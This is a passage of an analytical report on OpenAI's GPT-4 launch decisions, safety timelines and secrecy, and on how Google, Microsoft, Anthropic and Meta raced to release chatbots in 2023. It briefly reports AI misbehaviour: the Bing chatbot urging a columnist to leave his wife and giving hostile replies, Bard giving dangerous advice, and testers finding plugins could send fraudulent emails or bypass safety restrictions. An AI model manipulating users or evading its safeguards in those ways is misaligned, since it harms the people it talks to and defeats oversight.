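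In a separate evaluation of international stability, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed conditions that could speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, export control agreements and the exchange of unwritten know-how between scientists. It called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental".

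OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March without the further delay and gave no reason for rejecting it. It did explain its doubts about quiet publicity, writing that it had learned from "recent deployments" that a quiet strategy can have limited effect, particularly when a release offers new capabilities that are easy to use. It didn't name the deployments, but it must mainly have meant ChatGPT, which grew large despite a modest launch.

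### Six months or eight

In the PDF on OpenAI's website, section 2.12 gives the length of the safety work as "six months", but a comment in an online forum quotes the same sentence with "eight months".

Both quotations are almost certainly accurate, because OpenAI revised the text. In the forum's version, the footnote about the forecasters' expertise is number 25. In the PDF it is number 26, because OpenAI added a new footnote 25 saying that some safety work had begun even earlier, such as tests on checkpoints (versions of the model saved partway through training). The PDF is a later edition, since it mentions DALL·E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released months after GPT-4. OpenAI originally published the card both as a separate document and inside the technical report, where it started on page 39. In the later edition it starts on page 41.

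The launch edition therefore gave "eight months", and the revised edition gives "six months" and adds the footnote. OpenAI made the change quickly, since *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe*, published in March 2023, already quotes the report's figure as six months. OpenAI's public announcement gave six months from the start. On launch day, Willison (2023) quoted its statement that the company had spent six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4.

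The figure of eight months was probably a count of calendar months from August to March, but the actual gap was a little over seven months. OpenAI later said in *Our approach to AI safety*, which Tech Monitor reported on in April 2023, that it had spent "more than 6 months" after training making GPT-4 safer and more aligned. None of these figures separates time spent on safety from time spent making the product work.

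### A loud launch

OpenAI did not follow the forecasters' advice on publicity either. Its announcement claimed "human-level performance" on various professional and academic tests, and the technical report opened with GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, which placed it in the top 10% of test takers. Brockman demonstrated the model to developers in a live stream on the day of the release, according to *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A day later Fortune published Kahn's (2023) article *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*.

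By March 2023, any release of GPT-4 would have been front-page news, and a silent one might only have encouraged speculation. OpenAI also used the attention to warn people about the model's faults. Brockman told developers that GPT-4 was "not perfect" and worked best alongside people who checked its work. The system card, which included examples of harmful answers, was part of the publicity.

The lesson from ChatGPT is a weaker excuse than it seems. ChatGPT spread because it was free and open to everyone, whereas OpenAI restricted access to GPT-4, so quiet publicity had a better chance of working for GPT-4. If OpenAI really believed that quiet publicity hardly worked, it had more reason to delay the release, which was the other measure the forecasters had said would help.

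Cancelling a live stream would also have been a very small sacrifice for OpenAI compared with postponing its best product by half a year. OpenAI did neither, which suggests that acceleration risk had little influence on the launch itself, though it may have influenced the preparations.

### What OpenAI kept secret

The technical report disclosed unusually little. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, training method and how it had built the training data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It promised to share further details with additional outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh those considerations against the scientific value of openness.

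Many AI researchers were disappointed by OpenAI's secrecy. The founders had named the company for openness, but in Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, a March 2023 article in The Verge, Sutskever defended the secrecy and said of the company's earlier openness, "We were wrong."

Secrecy can serve both purposes that OpenAI gave. A rival that doesn't know how OpenAI built GPT-4 needs longer to match it, which protects OpenAI's lead and may also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. Secrecy also fits section 2.12, where OpenAI listed the exchange of know-how as something that speeds up development. However, it prevents outsiders from checking OpenAI's claims, and the company had a commercial reason to prefer it anyway, so it is weak evidence of restraint.

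OpenAI did publish one technical result that rivals could use. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls as training uses more computing power. OpenAI trained a series of small models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted their results to the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power, L is the loss, c is the loss that no amount of computing removes, and a and b are fitted constants. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI used the formula to predict the model's final loss, and the prediction was accurate.

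The company used a similar method to predict how many problems from one programming test GPT-4 would solve, this time from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. It registered the predictions before training ended. They were accurate for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI warned that some abilities remained hard to forecast.

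OpenAI argued, correctly, that such forecasts help a developer plan for safety. They also suggest that OpenAI had a fair idea of GPT-4's strength before it finished training, so it could have started preparing the release early. OpenAI kept its method secret, but it published good evidence that this kind of method worked. The result was encouraging for competitors deciding whether to spend heavily on a larger model, since it implied that much of the benefit was predictable.

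OpenAI was still keeping details of GPT-4 secret in May 2024, when Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models graded developers on transparency. The center's *OpenAI: GPT-4* recorded that the company had not disclosed, for example, whether it had augmented its training data. Rivals were catching up by then, so the competitive reason for secrecy remained.

### How much of the wait was restraint

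Ordinary product work probably explains most of the seven months. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that fine-tuning had made its models "more controllable and useful", so the same work helped with safety and sales. A model that refuses fewer innocent requests is more pleasant to use, and one that invents fewer facts is safer and more valuable to a business. OpenAI also improved GPT-4's behaviour using feedback from ChatGPT's users, which it did not have until December.

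*If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* argued that the safety work gave OpenAI a competitive advantage. This is plausible, because companies don't want a chatbot that insults their customers or explains how to launder money. But that advantage makes the safety figures weaker evidence of restraint, since a company that cared only about revenue would have wanted many of the same improvements. Such a company might have stopped sooner, though, and it would have had little reason to let ARC test for autonomous replication, which customers weren't asking for.

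The planned date is also evidence against a long voluntary delay. Roose's and Reuters' sources both described plans that pointed to early 2023. If they were right, GPT-4 came out roughly on schedule. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the forecasts changed the date. ChatGPT's success did not bring the date forward either, though OpenAI could have used GPT-4 to extend its lead. OpenAI may have been patient, or it may have lacked a finished product or enough chips to serve it.

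Even after these deductions, OpenAI showed some caution. Seven months was longer than it spent testing some of its later models, once rivals had caught up. No law required it to consult 50 experts, and a company indifferent to racing would hardly have commissioned the forecasts, let alone published advice that made its own decision look worse. The wait was partly restraint and partly product work, though nobody outside the company can say in what proportion. OpenAI cited concern about acceleration as "one of the reasons" for the wait in a document it published at the launch.

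Delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would have been a clearer test of restraint, because the main purpose would have been to slow a race. The model would have come out in September 2023, about thirteen months after training ended. In the meantime OpenAI would have lost subscription and API revenue, publicity and user feedback, and risked another company releasing a comparable model first. It decided that slowing the race did not justify these losses and this risk.

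That decision sets only a rough upper limit on what OpenAI would give up to reduce acceleration. Refusing was easy to justify if the forecasters expected a tiny reduction, but it would be much stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities if they expected a large one. OpenAI also did not disclose whether the forecasters considered a delay of one or two months, which it might have been willing to accept.

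OpenAI had respectable reasons to refuse a delay. It believed in exposing the public to AI gradually, and holding GPT-4 back would have meant a bigger jump from what people were used to. A delay would have done less good if competitors were already rushing because of ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not be sure how far behind they were. The forecasts were also experimental. But OpenAI published none of these arguments in section 2.12, where it had just explained why racing was dangerous. A slower race would have mostly benefited people outside OpenAI, while waiting would have hurt the company and the customers who wanted GPT-4. A capability lead did not change that, although it made waiting less risky than it would have been for a company with a close rival.

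## December 2022 to December 2023: how rivals responded

Other companies were already rushing to release chatbots by the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Google had announced one, Microsoft had built one into its search engine, and employees at both companies had warned that the products were not ready. This was a sharp change for Google, which had kept an earlier chatbot from the public for more than two years.

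### Google's unreleased chatbot

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, began building a chatbot called Meena as a side project. Google described it in a 2020 research paper but did not release it. The Wall Street Journal investigated why in a March 2023 article, which also appeared on Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Meena's developers had asked for a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given GPT-2, an early model. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said the leadership refused because Meena did not meet the safety and fairness standards in the AI principles Google adopted in 2018.

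De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer (the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models), developed Meena into LaMDA. Google tried LaMDA in Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, but executives would not allow a public demo. At a conference in May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Pichai asked both researchers to stay but did not promise a release, and in late 2021 they left to found a chatbot company, Character. In August 2022 Google began offering a limited version of LaMDA through an experimental app.

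Google worried about its reputation. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that Google had to act more conservatively than a small startup because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported. Google's staff remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that repeated racist slogans in 2016. Google had also been embarrassed in the summer of 2022, when one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and fired him.

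Accuracy was a problem too, since tools built on LaMDA had recommended restaurants that did not exist. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a former Google researcher said many people inside the company were nervous about replacing a page of links with a single answer, because Google did not want responsibility for that answer.

Google also stood to lose advertising revenue. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that digital advertising had brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue the year before. People who get a complete answer from a chatbot have little reason to click on an advertisement.

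Google's slow pace as a technical leader before ChatGPT is a poor guide to how OpenAI would behave with a lead. Caution and profit favoured the same decision at Google, so the company gave up very little by being careful. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its Ethical AI team until late 2020, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Gebru has a grievance, since she says Google fired her over a paper criticising language models, which Google disputes, but her explanation fits what Google did once it had such a reason. OpenAI had no advertising business to protect and a much smaller reputation.

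Google also delayed products rather than research. It went on training larger models and publishing much of the work, including methods that OpenAI used.

Google may not have had the better chatbot. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said ChatGPT's underlying technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that OpenAI had gained a real advantage by collecting feedback from the public for two years. If he was right, Google's caution kept its chatbot from gaining some of the quality that would have made a release safer. The author Robin Sloan, who had tried one of Google's AI writing tools, said in Fortune (2023) that he believed the company was being thoughtful and cautious.

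Because Google held LaMDA back, researchers who wanted to see their work in use left. Former Google researchers started Character, Cohere, Adept and other companies to build language models. This is a drawback of asking a leading lab to wait, since the lab can't stop its staff from leaving to work elsewhere.

### The code red

On 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Grant and Metz reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". According to a memo and an audio recording that the Times obtained, Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Until its conference in May, Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety (whose usual job was to prevent harm) and other departments to help develop and release AI products.

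Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their daily roles in 2019, but in December 2022 they returned for several meetings at Pichai's invitation. They reviewed the AI strategy and approved plans to put more chatbot features into the search engine. The Times reported this on 20 January 2023, in an article that Deccan Herald carried. Its reporters had also seen a slide presentation of Google's plans to unveil more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. On the same day, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced about 12,000 job cuts.

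Bloomberg later reported that Google wanted to add generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) within months to all its products with more than a billion users. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, Pichai was helping to design individual features, and one employee complained that the company was "throwing spaghetti at the wall". Google replied that it had mainly encouraged staff to test its own AI products, and that most employees would spend no extra time on AI. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but the Times' memo, recording and slides are strong evidence that the emergency was real.

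### Bard and the telescope

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft was due to present a new version of its Bing search engine. Pichai (2023) wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* that Bard would run on a small version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and so could serve more people. Trusted testers would use it first, and the public would get access within weeks.

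Google's advertisement for Bard contained a mistake. In an animation, a parent asked what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could share with a nine-year-old. Bard answered, among other things, that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken the first such pictures in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, shortly before Google presented its AI search features in Paris.

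Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day and closed 7.68% lower, according to The National (2023). The company lost about $100 billion in market value.

Bard's mistake was only part of the reason Alphabet's shares fell. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, also blamed an unimpressive presentation with no details about when Google would add Bard to its main search engine. Investors feared that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft's preview of Bing also contained factual errors that month, and Microsoft's shares rose by about 3% on the day Alphabet's fell. Investors seem to have punished Google for looking slow as well as careless, so the fall gave its managers reason both to test more thoroughly and to hurry.

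After Google published an advertisement containing an error, a company spokesperson said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which Google was starting that week.

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, a week after GPT-4's release and less than four months after ChatGPT's. At first it accepted only users in the United States and Britain, who had to join a waiting list. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, called it "an early experiment".

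### How Google changed its reviews

Between December and March, Google also set up a fast-track review process, the "Green Lane", and pressed the staff who checked AI projects for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. The Decoder and The Philadelphia Inquirer both described the process, drawing on the Times. According to slides seen by the Times, Google also planned to help development teams review their own work and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

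The change varied by product. For its search chatbot, Google prioritized getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation. For other products it set a lower bar, aiming to reduce rather than prevent hateful, dangerous and false content, for example by blocking certain words. Google had also considered limiting prototypes to 500,000 users, according to Li's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) added that such prototypes might have lower safety standards and carry a warning about false or offensive output.

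Lower standards are defensible for a small group of users who have been warned in advance, and OpenAI justified iterative deployment in much the same way. But the company has to keep the limit on users even under pressure, and one that has just declared an emergency is poorly placed to do so.

The Times gave a more detailed account in April 2023, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. After ChatGPT came out, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives. He told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release AI and asked them to fast-track projects. Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards. This description of the meeting comes from a recording of Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, who had attended and was telling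 her staff about it.

In March two reviewers on Gennai's team assessed Bard and recommended against its imminent release. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had added risks. She said the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment.

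Both sides agree that Gennai changed the document but disagree about whether her changes weakened it. Her defence is in some ways more worrying than the accusation. If reviewers at Google could not recommend against releasing an experiment, managers could avoid an unwelcome recommendation by calling a product experimental, and Google did describe Bard that way. Google might answer that Bard's waiting list and prominent warnings made it a genuine experiment, and that someone more senior should make such decisions anyway.

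Bloomberg reported similar complaints from 18 current and former Google employees. In February, one had called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. According to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"*, about 7,000 colleagues saw the message and many agreed. Bard had given staff dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving. Other employees thought Google's checks worked well and Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

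Nobody has published a test that settles which group was right. The change in Google's decisions matters more. In 2020 its safety principles were enough to keep Meena from the public, but in 2023 two reviewers could not stop Bard's release. Google said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate in the meantime, and the public had become used to chatbots that make things up. But Google's commercial interest had also reversed, because a product that once threatened its search business now looked necessary to defend it. Gebru told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the people warning about harm at Google had never had much power.

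### Microsoft and the Bing chatbot

Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. It said Bing ran on an OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, and confirmed on 14 March that the model was GPT-4. People had been using GPT-4, in a form adapted for search, for five weeks before OpenAI released it under its own name.

Some users soon found Bing's behaviour disturbing. In a long conversation with New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users reported hostile replies. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each because the chatbot tended to go wrong in long exchanges. It later relaxed the limit. OpenAI had been testing and tuning GPT-4, Bing's underlying model, for six months by then, so the episode shows that a new product can fail in ways that tests on its model don't catch.

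From about May 2022, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in several documents that the technology behind its planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking, the Times reported in the article that Communications Today reprinted. Ethics specialists on the project said they could not find out what data OpenAI had used to train its systems, but Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that key people had access to the data. In mid-March 2023 Microsoft laid off the rest of its Ethics and Society team, though Crampton said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

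Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, argued for speed in an internal email that month, writing that it was an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about things that the company could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run just because it had started first, sometimes by a margin of weeks.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was just as open about targeting Google. In an interview with The Verge on the day of the launch, he said he hoped Google would come out and show that it could dance, and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Microsoft had little to lose, because Bing had a small share of the search market. Google earned $149 billion a year from search, so any change that made search less profitable would hurt it far more.

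Nadella's remark bears on how to judge OpenAI's restraint, because a lab's partner can race on its behalf even while the lab holds back its own release. OpenAI owned the strongest model and wrote in its system card that it was worried about speeding up a race. Microsoft, its main investor, could use that model to provoke Google, the largest company in the field. Microsoft decided which product to put the model in, when to launch it and how heavily to advertise it. Google could see the threat to its search business without knowing anything about the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and it responded to the product.

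This complicates the further six-month delay that OpenAI's forecasters considered, though it does not excuse OpenAI, which chose to give Microsoft the model and stood to gain from its success. By 14 March, delaying GPT-4 would have meant keeping it out of ChatGPT and the API, and probably also asking Microsoft to withdraw a product it had just unveiled. If Microsoft had not withdrawn it, Google would have felt almost as much pressure as before. OpenAI did not mention Bing when it discussed acceleration in the system card, and it is unknown whether the forecasters took Bing into account.

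### Anthropic, Meta and Gemini

Anthropic, which had kept Claude from the public in 2022, released it on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4. It sold Claude to businesses first and opened it to the general public in the United States and Britain in July. By Anthropic's own reasoning, ChatGPT helped bring about Claude's release. Anthropic had also found a large partner of its own in Google. Pichai mentioned their new cloud-computing partnership in the post announcing Bard.

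Meta took a different approach by distributing its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In July Meta released Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use it commercially for free. A developer can't take back weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas it can close a chatbot or change its safeguards.

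ChatGPT probably did not cause the first LLaMA release, since Meta had already given researchers a large language model called OPT in May 2022. But ChatGPT did change the mood inside the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in January 2023 that employees had circulated memos urging Meta to approve AI projects faster. That month Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said publicly that the company's earlier chatbot, BlenderBot, had been boring "because it was made safe".

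Google took until the end of 2023 to produce a model it presented as a match for GPT-4. In April 2023 it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a newspaper investigation based on interviews with 11 current and former employees, described the merger as part of an overhaul meant to launch products quickly. At its May conference, Google said the new group was training a model called Gemini.

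Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, just over a year after ChatGPT's release. It put Gemini Pro, the middle of three versions, into Bard the same day. It held back the largest, Gemini Ultra, until early 2024, saying it needed to complete safety checks, including red-teaming by outside experts, and refine the model further. Google was far behind OpenAI commercially but still delayed its strongest model by about two months. Because the delay also gave Google time to improve the product, it is unclear how much of it was due to safety, as with OpenAI's longer wait to release GPT-4.

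### What ChatGPT caused

Microsoft had chosen its course before the public heard of ChatGPT. According to the Times, Nadella previewed OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022. He asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then write the result in English letters, and was so impressed that he pushed every product team to adopt the technology. Microsoft's ethicists had given their first warnings even earlier, and the company started to break up their team that October. Access to GPT-4 therefore explains the Bing chatbot much better than ChatGPT does. ChatGPT's success may have hurried the launch, and it certainly gave Bing a bigger audience.

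Google had also planned many of the products on its list before ChatGPT's release, and the release mostly changed their deadlines. Its review council met less than two weeks after the release to discuss plans that already included an image generator, a wallpaper maker for phones, a program for displaying shoes in 3D and tools for writing code. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, said the company had been demonstrating search tools with generated answers internally since early 2022.

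It is less clear whether Bard was a response to ChatGPT. Lemoine said that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022 but dropped the idea after his claims caused controversy, and that it had planned a full release for the end of that year. ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI business, has also claimed that Google nearly launched its chatbot before OpenAI did. If they are right, Bard came out later than Google had originally intended, and ChatGPT did not force a reluctant company to release a chatbot.

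Neither man is an ideal source. Lemoine lost his job in the summer of 2022 and could hardly have known Google's plans for December, and Suleyman now works for a competitor. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Pichai and Dean were still defending the decision to hold LaMDA back, though Dean added that Google wanted to get language models into real products. According to Wikipedia's article *Bard (chatbot)*, Google told employees in January to speed up work on a ChatGPT competitor. It announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event. Google may well have intended to release a chatbot eventually, but competition determined when Bard appeared and how little testing it had received.

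ChatGPT's influence is clearest in Google's internal rules. The Green Lane, Walker's instructions to the review council and the lower bar for some products all came within weeks of its release. The Times, drawing on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft, reported that ChatGPT's success had made both companies more willing to take risks. Google's new rules also did the most to weaken safety work, so they are the best evidence from this period that one company's release can lower another's standards.

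ChatGPT's enormous popularity, which OpenAI had not expected, alarmed Google. Google had not declared an emergency when Meta opened its own chatbot, BlenderBot, to the public in August 2022. Google already had LaMDA in a limited app and search prototypes in its offices, so ChatGPT probably brought Google's public chatbot forward by months rather than years.

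## March 2023 to early 2024: the size of the lead and what OpenAI released

GPT-4 stayed ahead of other companies' public models for almost a year, longer than any model has since. How much this lead allowed OpenAI to slow down depends on how far behind its rivals were and whether OpenAI knew it.

### GPT-4's 352 days

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These are its scores for some of the main models of the period:

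| Model | Developer | Date | Score | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 121.4–133.4 |
| GPT-4 (June version) | OpenAI | 13 June 2023 | 121.7 | 118.4–125.2 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 11 July 2023 | 119.4 | 115.7–125.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | 18 July 2023 | 113.2 | 109.6–116.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google | 6 December 2023 | 116.7 | 113.9–121.1 |
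| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.9 | 124.5–131.9 |

GPT-4 led for 352 days. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, and the median lead since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks. Epoch counts GPT-4's lead as ending on the date in Claude 3 Opus's version name, but Anthropic released that model to the public a few days later, on 4 March 2024.

GPT-4's closest rival in 2023 was Claude 2, which scored 6.5 points lower. The top score rose by about 35 points in the 37 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026), or nearly a point a month. At that average rate, Claude 2 was about seven months of progress behind GPT-4. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored lower still, slightly below the GPT-3.5 version that OpenAI had released a month earlier.

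The intervals are wide, and those of GPT-4 and Claude 2 overlap, so the index alone does not prove that GPT-4 was clearly better. The end of the lead is even less certain, because Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by only one point and Epoch counts any increase as a change at the top. Epoch calculated the scores years later from tests that mostly did not exist in 2023, so OpenAI did not have them at the time.

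No OpenAI model beat GPT-4 on the index during those 352 days either, but this is partly because Epoch has no score for the first versions of GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's main new model of late 2023. The June version of GPT-4 scored four points below the original, though the difference could be noise.

### What people preferred

Chatbot Arena, a website run by the research group LMSYS Org, measured the lead differently. A visitor typed a question, two anonymous models answered it, and the visitor voted for the better answer. LMSYS turned the votes into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. A model rated d points above another is expected to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, or about 64% for a 100-point advantage.

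LMSYS Org's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) ranked GPT-4 first, based on 27,000 votes cast between 24 April and 22 May, followed by Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT's model and a smaller Claude. PaLM 2, Google's newest model, was sixth with a rating of 1042, nearly tied with Vicuna-13B (1054), a small chatbot that academics had built from Meta's LLaMA. These rankings suggest that in spring 2023 OpenAI's nearest competitor was Anthropic, the startup it had worried about in November 2022, and that Google was much further behind.

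Versions of GPT-4 led the Chatbot Arena ranking until 26 March 2024, according to the news site ForkLog. Claude 3 Opus then took first place by 1253 points to 1251, as MSPoweruser reported in *Claude 3 Opus beats OpenAI's GPT-4 in important chatbot ranking*. With a two-point lead, Claude would be expected to win 50.3% of votes against GPT-4. An updated GPT-4 had regained first place by 12 April, although Claude kept its advantage on long questions, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena benchmark* (2024).

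Votes measure what people like, including a model's style. The site was also missing Google's strongest models when Claude took the lead, as Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* noted. But the votes and the index give the same order for 2023 and differ by only about a month on when the lead ended. The programmer Simon Willison told Ars Technica that GPT-4 was more than a year old and "it took that year for anyone else to catch up", and he repeated this on his blog (Willison (2024)).

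### Google's claim

Google claimed to have caught up earlier. When it announced Gemini in December 2023, it said Gemini Ultra beat the best published results on 30 of 32 academic benchmarks. Google emphasized the model's score of 90.0% on MMLU, an exam-style test on which GPT-4 had scored 86.4%.

The two companies had run the test differently. Google had Gemini write out its reasoning and answer each question 32 times, then took the most common answer if enough of them agreed. OpenAI's figure came from the usual method, in which the model sees five worked examples and answers once. Google's technical report gave both models' results under both methods. Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 by 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 attempts, and GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with one. Both leads were 2.7 points, which is better evidence of a draw than of a Google lead. Google also compared Gemini with the original GPT-4,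 not GPT-4 Turbo.

The public could not use Gemini Ultra until 8 February 2024, so even if it matched GPT-4, it shortens the lead by only about three weeks. Gemini Ultra is more relevant to what OpenAI might have believed in December, when the company had good reason to think that its largest competitor had a comparable model almost ready.

### Users and revenue

OpenAI's commercial lead was much larger than its capability lead. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. In November, Altman said that 100 million people were using it every week and that two million developers were building on OpenAI's models. The traffic analysis firm Similarweb estimated that Bard's website drew roughly a tenth as many visits as ChatGPT's in 2023, but also that visits to ChatGPT fell by almost 10% in June, the first monthly decline.

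Altman reportedly told employees in October 2023 that OpenAI's revenue was running at $1.3 billion a year. Press estimates of the annual rate in December ranged from $1.6 billion to $2 billion. OpenAI had expected just under $30 million for the whole of 2022, so it had become a large business in about a year. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at about $100 million a year in autumn 2023. None of these figures came from published accounts.

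### How close OpenAI thought its rivals were

OpenAI's leaders gave different impressions to different audiences. On 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release, Sutskever told The Verge that it was "competitive out there" and that many companies wanted to build the same thing. He was defending OpenAI's secrecy, which was easier to justify if rivals were close. But he also said GPT-4 had taken almost all of OpenAI a very long time to produce, which suggests he did not expect anyone to match it within a few months.

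In June an investor in New Delhi asked Altman whether a small Indian team with $10 million could build something substantial. Altman said it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but that they should try anyway. He later complained that people had taken the remark out of context. It shows only that, as most people would have expected, he did not fear tiny startups.

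In late August 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Google would soon have several times as much computing power for training as OpenAI had used on GPT-4. Altman joked on Twitter that Google had got the author to publish its internal marketing chart. But in September the press reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI was hurrying to release image features, and working on a new model called Gobi, to get ahead of Google's Gemini model.

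The September reports are probably a better guide than the joke, because they described behaviour inside the company and the joke was meant for the public. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI saw Google as a challenger by September 2023, even though Google's best public model was still far behind GPT-4. Google had been training Gemini since at least May, and OpenAI could not see how good it was. OpenAI therefore felt less safe than the chart of public models suggests.

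### What OpenAI released

Between March and November 2023 OpenAI launched a major product or feature about once a month:

| Date | Release | First users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | Developer access to ChatGPT's model, at a tenth of the price of earlier GPT-3.5 models | Any developer |
| 14 March | GPT-4 | Paying subscribers, and developers on a waiting list |
| 23 March | Plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services | A small group, then all subscribers from May |
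| 18 May | iPhone app | The public in the United States |
| 13 June | Lower prices, and a way for models to call other software | Developers |
| 6 July | Code Interpreter, which writes and runs programs and analyses files | Subscribers |
| 28 August | ChatGPT Enterprise | Businesses |
| 25 September | Voice conversations and image input | Subscribers and businesses, over two weeks |
| 6 November | GPT-4 Turbo, and tools for making custom chatbots | Paying developers and subscribers |

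None of the releases in the table after 14 March was a plainly more capable underlying model, at least by the published measures. OpenAI was mostly making GPT-4 cheaper, connecting it to other software or offering it to more people. GPT-4 Turbo, whose safety review became a matter of dispute, cost developers a third as much as GPT-4 for the text they sent and half as much for the text they got back. It could take in 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, compared with about 8,000 for the standard GPT-4.

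Long inputs were one of the few areas where OpenAI had been behind, because Anthropic had given Claude a 100,000-token limit in May. GPT-4 Turbo passed that limit six months later, and Anthropic doubled its own within about two weeks. OpenAI had a clear lead in overall capability but was still competing with Anthropic on individual features.

A new feature can also affect safety without a new model. Plugins are the best example because they let a chatbot act on the internet as well as write text. OpenAI announced them nine days after GPT-4 and wrote in the announcement that its testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent emails or get around safety restrictions. It therefore started with a small group of users, then opened the feature to all subscribers about seven weeks later.

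OpenAI sometimes withdrew a feature. In early July it switched off ChatGPT's web browsing because the tool could display text from paywalled pages, and it restored browsing in late September. The problem was copyright rather than safety, but the episode supports OpenAI's claim that releasing a product in steps lets it correct mistakes.

### Image input

OpenAI advertised GPT-4 in March 2023 as able to understand pictures, and Brockman showed it turning a paper sketch into a working website. But the only outside partner with access was Be My Eyes, an app that describes blind people's surroundings to them. ChatGPT's subscribers got image input on 25 September, more than six months later. According to OpenAI's system card for the feature, training finished in 2022, so OpenAI released image input at least nine months after training, a longer gap than for text.

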